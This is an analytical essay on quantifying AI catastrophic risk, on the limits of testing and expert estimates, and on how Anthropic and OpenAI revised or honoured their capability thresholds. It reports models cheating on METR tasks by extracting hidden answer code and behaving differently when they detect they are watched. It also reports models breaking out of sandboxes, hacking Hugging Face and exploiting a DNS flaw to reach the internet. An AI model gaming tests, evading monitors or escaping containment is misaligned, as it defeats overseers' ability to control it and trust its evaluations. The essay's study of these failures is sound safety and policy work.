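A developer can run 30,000 trials of a chatbot, but those trials measure failures per session, while the limits discussed so far are yearly. If a model handles a billion sessions a year and the yearly chance of a disaster must stay below 1 in 10,000, the chance per session must stay below 1 in 10 trillion. Showing that by testing would take 30 trillion sessions without a disaster.

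The trials also have to resemble real use. Attackers search for a prompt that works and then share it, so testing 30,000 ordinary requests reveals little about a trick that thousands of people will copy from a forum.

When the model changes, the developer needs to argue that the old trials still apply, and new trials can support part of that argument. About 300 trials of the new version without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100, and about 3,000 rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, so a developer can quickly show that an update hasn't made the model drastically worse. To keep claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 without running another 30,000 trials, the developer also needs a good reason to believe that the update didn't cause a smaller increase, and such reasons are hard to find for a neural network.

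### Building an estimate from its parts

When a disaster is too rare to count, engineers usually estimate the probability of each step that leads to it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose doing this for AI with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities.

Each node in the diagram is a variable, such as how convincingly a model writes, with several possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. Nodes with no arrows leading into them need a starting probability. Every other node needs a table of probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. Software can then calculate the probability of the final outcome and recalculate it when someone enters new evidence.

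Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The arrows run from nodes such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering to a final node, which is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues offer the network as an illustration and don't calculate a risk with it, but they cite research that shows how the arithmetic might go. In one experiment, automated AI phishing got clicks from 54% of its targets, compared with 12% for traditional phishing, and an AI detector in the same study caught 97.25% of phishing emails. If AI writes 30% of phishing emails and a filter works as well as that detector, the chance that an email gets a click is

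(0.3 × 54% + 0.7 × 12%) × 2.75% ≈ 0.7%.

If new evidence raises AI's share to 90%, the answer doubles to 1.4%. If attackers then learn to get around the filter, so that it catches only 80% of their emails, the answer rises to 10%. The filter's performance against attackers who adapt affects this answer far more than AI's share of the emails does, and it is much harder to measure.

Jackson and colleagues would take their inputs from benchmark scores, exercises in which people try to break a model's safeguards, threat intelligence, crime records and studies of how employees behave. The output could be the probability that risk is "Low", "Medium", "High" or "Intolerable". Analysts could vary one input at a time to see which matters most, or start from a bad outcome and work backwards to its likely causes.

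The network depends on expert judgement almost everywhere. Experts help choose the nodes and arrows, and they supply probabilities where data are missing. Somebody also has to decide how much weight to give their opinions. One method treats an opinion as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert estimates that an attack succeeds 10% of the time, and 10 of 50 real attacks succeed. The combined estimate is 15% if the opinion counts as 50 observations, but 11% if it counts as 450. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and no record of intolerable outcomes to check a network against.

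### Nine networks with numbers in them

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, a network multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does, to give an expected yearly loss in dollars.

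To estimate what AI adds, nine cybersecurity experts judged how each of these factors would change if a model could solve increasingly difficult hacking problems. A single network could require 50 estimates from each expert, so the human experts assessed only the network for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight networks, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

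On the ransomware network, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, which lowered the averages regardless of AI's actual effect.

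Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They publish the figures so that other experts can see which ones they disagree with, an advantage over a verdict of "moderate risk".

Still, a short calculation shows how far such an estimate can be from a usable one. If each of the four factors could be ten times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about

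10^√4 = 100

in either direction. A central estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year would then be compatible with anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. If the errors all ran the same way, as they might if the experts shared a mistaken assumption, the range would be wider still.

### How uncertain the measurements are

Better experiments could replace some of these judgements. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

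Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily miss an important effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required at least 600 participants, by a standard calculation.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

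Suppose the yearly risk of a biological attack is 5 in 100,000 without AI and rises in proportion to this multiplier, and the limit is 10 in 100,000. The central estimate puts the risk at 7.1 in 100,000, which is within the limit, but the upper end of the interval puts it at 13.1, which exceeds it. This interval reflects uncertainty about only one laboratory task, done by beginners using last year's models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools and more practised users could all change it.

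Measuring what a model can do on its own can also be difficult, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

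| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, the gap represents about a year and a half of progress. None of the three methods is clearly right. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the model could have done the work.

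METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to decide, but the evidence is much less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

The problem has continued with later models. METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons greatly overstate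 what AI can do in real research, where success is harder to define. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

Experts' predictions have not been a reliable substitute. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the people with AI to finish the core tasks, and about 5% did. At least one prominent forecast about AI research erred in the other direction. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which overlaps METR's range only at its lowest point, according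 to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't easily check who was closer, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. But if experts can overestimate one danger and underestimate another, adjusting all their estimates in the same direction won't correct them.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. METR saw "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol and, as described earlier, OpenAI's later Astra model changed its explanations when it detected that it was being watched. Neither observation proves that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, but either one makes a clean test record less convincing.

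If a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 10% show how it behaves unobserved. The 30,000 clean trials then count as 3,000, and testers can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, none of the trials count. Testers can search its written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, but they will miss the cases where it doesn't write this down.

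More testing alone can't solve this. If 80 of 100 models are safe, 15 misbehave openly, and 5 are unsafe but behave well in tests, a thorough test removes only the 15. The share of unsafe models drops from 20% to about 6% (5 of 85) and stays there whether the tester runs 30,000 trials or 30 million.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they don't get in an ordinary evaluation before release.

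Developers could estimate risk better by comparing how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real work that it has no reason to think is a test. If it tries to get around restrictions in 1 of every 10,000 test sessions but 10 of every 10,000 working sessions, the developer learns that the tests understate the rate tenfold and can adjust for that. This works only for misbehaviour that monitors can catch, and only where a single failure does little damage.

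### How confident a reviewer has to be

The "95% confidence" in the sample-size calculation accounts only for chance variation in the trials. It doesn't account for the possibility that the trials were unrepresentative, that the experts left out an attack, or that the model detected that it was being tested.

A reviewer has to allow for those possibilities separately, as in the earlier example of a developer whose past safety cases had broken. The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the certainty that the reviewer needs. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the safety case puts the risk at 1 in 20,000, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were unsound. If d is the reviewer's doubt, meaning the probability that the argument is unsound, the model meets the limit only when

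(1 − d) × 1/20,000 + d × 1/100 ≤ 1/10,000.

This gives a d of about 0.5%, so the reviewer has to be 99.5% sure that the argument is sound. If the case depends on all twenty of its claims, and the doubts about them are independent, the reviewer has to be about 99.98% sure of each one. At 99% each, the reviewer could be only 82% sure of the whole case.

Few people could honestly claim that much certainty about an argument for a new AI model. A second argument can help. If a reviewer sees a 5% chance that a model is capable of serious harm and a 5% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.25%, provided the two doubts are independent. If both arguments rely on tests that the model might recognise as tests, the second adds much less.

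### Capability thresholds or larger margins

One response to this uncertainty is to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for now. Testers can at least observe a capability, but they can only guess how many terrorists will try to use it next year. A threshold also removes several uncertain factors from the decision.

The forum post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that a company choosing a capability threshold also chooses a tolerance for risk, whether or not it realises this. The post describes a typical argument about whether a set of safeguards is good enough. One person fears an attack that kills a million people, and the other puts the chance at 5% and considers that acceptable. They disagree about the risk and about how much of it to accept, and no capability test can settle either question. Murray and colleagues add that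 a company can't know how much its safeguards reduce risk if it never estimates the risk.

The measurements above also weaken the case for thresholds. METR's results for one model differed by a factor of 24, so whether it crossed a threshold at a 40-hour time horizon would have depended on the scoring. In biology, models were already outperforming experts on written tests when they gave beginners at most modest help in the laboratory, so a threshold based on those tests would have been too cautious for the models of mid-2025. An overly cautious threshold costs money and causes inconvenience, which is better than one that is too lax, but nobody can assume that every threshold will err on the side of caution.

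The alternative is to keep the risk estimate and leave a larger margin when it is uncertain. The European Code already requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size, which could be based on the range of each estimate. The upper end of the biology estimate is less than twice the central figure, so a twofold margin would cover it. The four-factor total could be wrong by a factor of 100, so its central estimate would have to be 1 in a million to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. A developer that gathered better data could then use more of the permitted risk, which gives it a reason to pay for larger trials.

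A developer would also have a reason to make its estimates look more certain than they are. The estimates from Murray and colleagues' simulated experts varied less than those from the human experts, so a developer that used simulated experts could claim a smaller margin without learning anything more about the risk. An outside body would therefore need to choose the experts and the method.

A margin also doesn't help much if the whole argument might be unsound. In the earlier calculation, cutting the safety case's estimate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in a million only reduces how certain the reviewer must be that the argument is sound from 99.5% to 99%. Past a certain point, the developer should work on a second argument, or on limiting the damage if the first one fails.

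### Evidence that would decide between them

Checking forecasts could settle some of this disagreement. A risk model of ransomware implies a certain number of attacks and amount of damage each year, which researchers can compare with what happens. If analysts publish twenty ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the true figure, about eighteen should contain it. If only twelve do, the ranges are too narrow, and so are any margins based on them. Separate teams should also estimate the same risk without seeing each other's work. If their estimates differed threefold, a workable margin would still be possible, but if they differed a thousandfold, a limit of 1 in 10,000 couldn't yet guide a decision.

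For capability thresholds, researchers need to check instead whether test scores predict how much a model helps people in practice. They could repeat the biology trial with several models of different strengths and enough participants to detect a doubling. If models with higher scores consistently gave more help, a score could reasonably stand in for part of the risk. Otherwise, a threshold based on scores would be little better than a guess, however precisely testers measured them.

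Whether risk can be estimated well enough may depend on the kind of harm. Fraud and ransomware happen often enough for analysts to correct their estimates every year, so a risk limit with a margin is a realistic aim for them. Engineered pandemics and loss of control have no such record, and society can't let them happen in order to build one. For those dangers, it is more practical to act when a model reaches a capability threshold, and to publish a rough risk estimate alongside the threshold to make the assumptions visible. A developer shouldn't describe a model below that threshold as having met a risk limit of 1 in 10,000.

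Nuclear engineers also started with poor estimates. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* says that publishing them drew in outside critics and, over time, made reactors safer. AI analysts could do the same, but a reactor runs for decades while engineers refine their estimate of its risk. An AI model may be out of date before its first trial ends, as happened in the biology study, where two new models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work.

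## Whether developers' thresholds have held when models reached them

A capability threshold protects people only if the developer obeys it when a model reaches it. Obeying usually means adding the safeguards the threshold calls for, or holding the model back until they are ready. But the developer can also change the threshold. The change is a refinement if new evidence about the danger shows that the old threshold was in the wrong place, and a loosening if the danger looks the same but obeying has become too burdensome. Either kind of change may permit more, so the reasons for it matter as much as the wording.

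Anthropic and OpenAI offer the best evidence, because both published thresholds in 2023 and have since built models that reached them or came close.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, according to the text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the commitment as also covering deployment.

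On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. The table compares the old commitment with the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. In the new policy, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could automate AI research. Every row covers a case in which Anthropic's own safeguards aren't ready.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
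| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly leads | Pause | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own protections match theirs |
| A rival with weak safeguards is level or close behind | Pause, unless Anthropic used its exception for reckless rivals | No promise to delay |
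| A model could replace scarce weapons experts but couldn't automate AI research | Pause | A promise of protections, but not of delay |

Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where it has made no commitments. It added that assurance in April and called the change mostly a clarification.

The third row matters most, because frontier companies usually have close rivals and can rarely be sure how good those rivals' safeguards are. The first row binds Anthropic only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a comparable model.

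Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

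Those reasons concern Anthropic's rivals, not the danger from its own models, so the change loosened its commitment. It may still have been justified, because dropping out of a race can sometimes raise the total risk, as the earlier example of a careful company and a careless one showed. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise based on a forecast, before it knew whether it would have to keep it.

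thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly and explained it. A company that expects to break a promise does less harm by admitting it early than by waiting until a dangerous model is ready.

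Anthropic also took on new disclosure duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals would pose much of that risk anyway. If an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. These duties are useful, but outsiders can now mostly ask whether Anthropic explained a decision not to pause, whereas under the old promise they could have asked whether it had paused when its policy said it should.

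### Smaller changes to the same policy

Anthropic keeps a log of its revisions, which shows how often it has adjusted particular thresholds and requirements. The most telling changes are below.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own gets more testing, not automatically stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability didn't call for those safeguards |
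| October 2024 | Full assessments can follow six months of accumulated improvements, up from three | Frequent testing left teams too little time to test well |
| October 2024 | A new threshold covers AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests before it builds a model at the current level | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups |
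| May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was likelier to come from tricking a model than from stealing it |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research isn't crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere | The overall trend might then continue without speeding up |

The change on self-copying looks like a genuine refinement, because Anthropic justified it by how dangerous the ability was and added a stricter threshold for AI research in the same revision. The insider change is harder to judge. Anthropic also justified it by the level of danger, but the change made the company's "ASL-3" security standard easier to meet in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The reasoning may be sound, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it if Anthropic had published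 it well before it needed the standard.

Anthropic has found the threshold for automated research especially hard to define, and has revised it twice since February. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. So does a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Doubling here means two years' progress in one. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by

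9 × 9 = 81.

The July revision addresses the case where other sources of progress decline. If Anthropic's progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI, and AI tools bring it back to that pace, the tools have doubled what the company would otherwise achieve, but it hasn't crossed the threshold. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. It also means that AI could account for half of the company's progress, and people could understand less and less of the research, before the company crossed the threshold.

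The wording could soon matter, because METR's November estimate put Anthropic's progress at about twice its former pace. METR may not have measured exactly what the policy requires, which includes a comparison with the fastest extended progress made before AI contributed much. But if Anthropic decides it has crossed the threshold, the promises of delay in the first two rows of the earlier table could apply, and it would need an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. Another change to the definition now would be hard to accept as a refinement unless Anthropic published the evidence for it.

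### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company's Preparedness Framework treats a model as "High" in cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A "Critical" model can exploit such flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

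OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI treated a new model as High | Released it, and strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch |
| July | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Tests couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical | Stopped Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
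| 28 August | New requirements for training were in place | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Further tests put Astra at Critical | Announced a release with limits on hacking |
| 20 September | A model in training got limited internet access | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly in internal safety tests | Held back a release planned for October |
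| 5 November | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical | Launched it |

The decision on 7 August is good evidence that a threshold can affect what a company does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after the company concluded that it couldn't rule out the higher level. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that lacked the stricter controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It did so despite an obvious commercial reason to interpret the results more favourably.

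Three weeks of further testing confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

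OpenAI met its limit by adding safeguards, without changing the definition of Critical. AFP reported that Astra's release began on 3 September. OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access later to people who defend computer systems. The safeguards could also block ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

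### Were the safeguards sufficient?

It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI met its limit by enough, because, as explained earlier, it doesn't publish the level of risk it accepts. Its test results do show a large improvement. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber work, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, or nearly fivefold. But attackers can try again. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

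1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

This figure differs from the chance of a successful cyberattack because OpenAI also uses software that screens for misuse and watches high-risk accounts across several conversations. Still, the calculation shows why a refusal rate alone isn't enough. An outsider would need to know how often a persistent attacker gets past all the protections together.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems when given a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it is less reliable than it appears because Astra could sometimes tell that it was being watched.

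Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders make the final judgement. They can approve or reject what its Safety Advisory Group recommends, with oversight from a board committee. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff do the underlying work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

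### Accidents below the threshold

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says none of the models involved was due for release, and that it later deactivated and encrypted an internal research prototype that had taken part.

OpenAI hadn't yet designated any model as Critical, so the framework's rule about safeguards during development didn't apply. The company believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the break-in, but those safeguards weren't used in the test. OpenAI could follow its rule about High models exactly and still have a serious accident, because the rule was mainly about customers and the danger arose inside the company.

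OpenAI's response is the clearest case of the company refining its limits on new evidence, and it made them stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

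The same post describes new controls meant to stop a single compromised program or service from giving a model access to the internet. OpenAI had only started putting the new security requirements in place when a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, just over three weeks after the company restarted the large training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the model exploited a mistake in how OpenAI had configured DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

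OpenAI ended that 11-day pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents that OpenAI had set to attack its defences escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It also built a "Control Room" that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports.

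OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a difficult one. On 22 October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research described several other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI had already resumed training three weeks earlier, based on its own judgement that the repairs were good enough.

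California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation, and the incidents may vary widely in seriousness. But if the count is roughly right, OpenAI lost control of its models far more often than its models crossed a cyber threshold.

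### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to give up the October release date for GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that a developer will forgo a release because of its own safety standards. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It did worse in this respect than the original Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model to date only weeks before. OpenAI gave up the date even though it could have argued that users already had a similar model, or that monitors would catch most of the problems.

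In November, OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its standards, which leaves open a later release. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what score the model needed, so if it releases the model, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

The Preparedness Framework has the same problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole document, but OpenAI promised only to "evolve" it. In late September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its training practices, and no new edition of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December. Some of OpenAI's strictest current rules, such as the one on monitoring models at Sol's level, are therefore described in blog posts,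 and a company can abandon a practice described there more quietly than it can delete a clause from a published framework.

### Independent ratings

Outside assessors have tried to measure how firmly companies commit themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers from the group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

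A company that copied the best-scoring practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, at least triple what most companies scored. Companies had the most to gain on governance, where the best practices combined would have scored 75%, compared with 20% for the median company. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. Anthropic's assurance that it "would strongly consider pausing" is similar, because it would be almost impossible to show that the company had broken it.

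The assessors found that some companies had weakened commitments between editions without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Anthropic's log is a strength by that standard, even though some of the changes in it are unwelcome.

The assessors scored what the frameworks contained, not how companies behaved or how well they carried out their plans, so a high score doesn't mean that a company will keep its promises. Anthropic had the best score in 2025, but in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause. The assessors also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more ground, including safety practices outside the frameworks. It had 33 indicators in six areas when the SaferAI researchers described it.

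California's SB 53 gives developers' frameworks some legal force. According to the SaferAI study, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size is unlikely to determine whether a company follows its framework if it can afford to hold back its largest training run.

### What it cost to obey

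OpenAI's pauses were expensive but lasted only two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the autumn. The large run that it held back longer had restarted by the end of August. Anthropic's old promise could have required it to stop indefinitely while its rivals kept going. The evidence that companies will obey a threshold is therefore much better for delays of a few weeks than for anything longer.

The effect of the thresholds is also hard to separate from that of the accidents. Both of OpenAI's general training pauses followed a breach, and the first was also a response to intense public attention. The measures of 7 August are the best evidence that the threshold itself had an effect, because OpenAI took them in response to test results for a model that had no part in the break-in. But the break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so the company had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

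Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining new models doesn't settle the question either. The company says it made this decision independently of any incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It also hasn't linked the delay to a threshold in its policy. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down by choice, but not whether it would stop because a rule required it.

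No company has yet had to solve an open research problem, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, to pass a threshold while a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Pachocki's proposed limit could put several companies in that position. Anthropic's February rewrite, which declined to promise to wait, is the nearest thing to evidence about what they would do.

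## Rules for revising objectives without losing the endpoint

Developers need to be able to revise their limits, because some will turn out to be too high or too low. But a limit doesn't restrain a developer who can raise it whenever a model reaches it.

When a developer changes a limit, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether it learned something or just wanted to avoid meeting the old limit, since both can produce the same new number. Suppose a model needs stricter safeguards if it scores 50 or more on a hacking test, and the developer raises that limit to 70. The developer may have discovered that the test exaggerates how much a model helps attackers, or it may just have built a model that scores 65 and would have needed the stricter safeguards under the old limit.

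It helps to ask whether the developer would have made the same change if its new model had scored 30. A discovery about the test would still be a reason to raise the threshold, but a wish to release the model wouldn't. Outsiders can approximate this check by giving a reviewer the evidence and the risk limit, but not the model's score, and seeing whether the reviewer arrives at the same threshold.

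People can also change their minds in good faith about how much risk to accept. After a pandemic, voters might tolerate more risk from a model that speeds up vaccine research. But a company whose model has just failed a test shouldn't make that decision for them.

### What may change, and how easily

The table runs from what should change most freely to what should change least freely.

| What changes | Who should be able to change it | Condition |
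|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The developer, at any time | Old results stay on the record |
| Safeguards | The developer | The safety case still succeeds with the new safeguards |
| Capability thresholds | The developer can lower them; raising them takes outside consent | The acceptance criterion stays the same |
| Acceptance criterion | A legislature, or a regulator acting for it | The end state stays the same |
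| End state | The public, through the widest process available | Broad agreement, reached before anyone makes the change irreversible |

Each item serves the one below it. Developers collect evidence to find out whether their safeguards work, and use safeguards to make passing a threshold safe. The threshold is a proxy for the acceptance criterion, which is meant to keep a long series of decisions heading toward the agreed end state. A developer can therefore change one item and check the change against the next.

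A company that changes two neighbouring items together can't check either against a fixed one. If it announces a higher capability threshold and a higher risk limit in the same document, it can show that the two agree, but not that either is right. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability, which can rise over time, allow this check only if the human control they are supposed to protect stays fixed.

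### Five rules for a revision

A developer should announce a revision before it sees the results that the revision affects, much as the European Code makes providers settle their criteria before a model goes on sale. Suppose a developer that waits can choose among five defensible ways to score a hacking test, and a model that is really over the threshold has a 10% chance of slipping under it on each. If the five results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes the model is

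1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A developer that picked its method in advance would wrongly pass the model only 10% of the time. In practice, scoring methods tend to agree with one another, so the gap would be smaller, but a developer would be just as tempted to pick the method after seeing the results.

When a developer revises a threshold, it should derive the new one from the same risk limit as the old one and publish the calculation. Critics can then dispute a particular figure, such as the number of attackers, instead of the developer's good faith.

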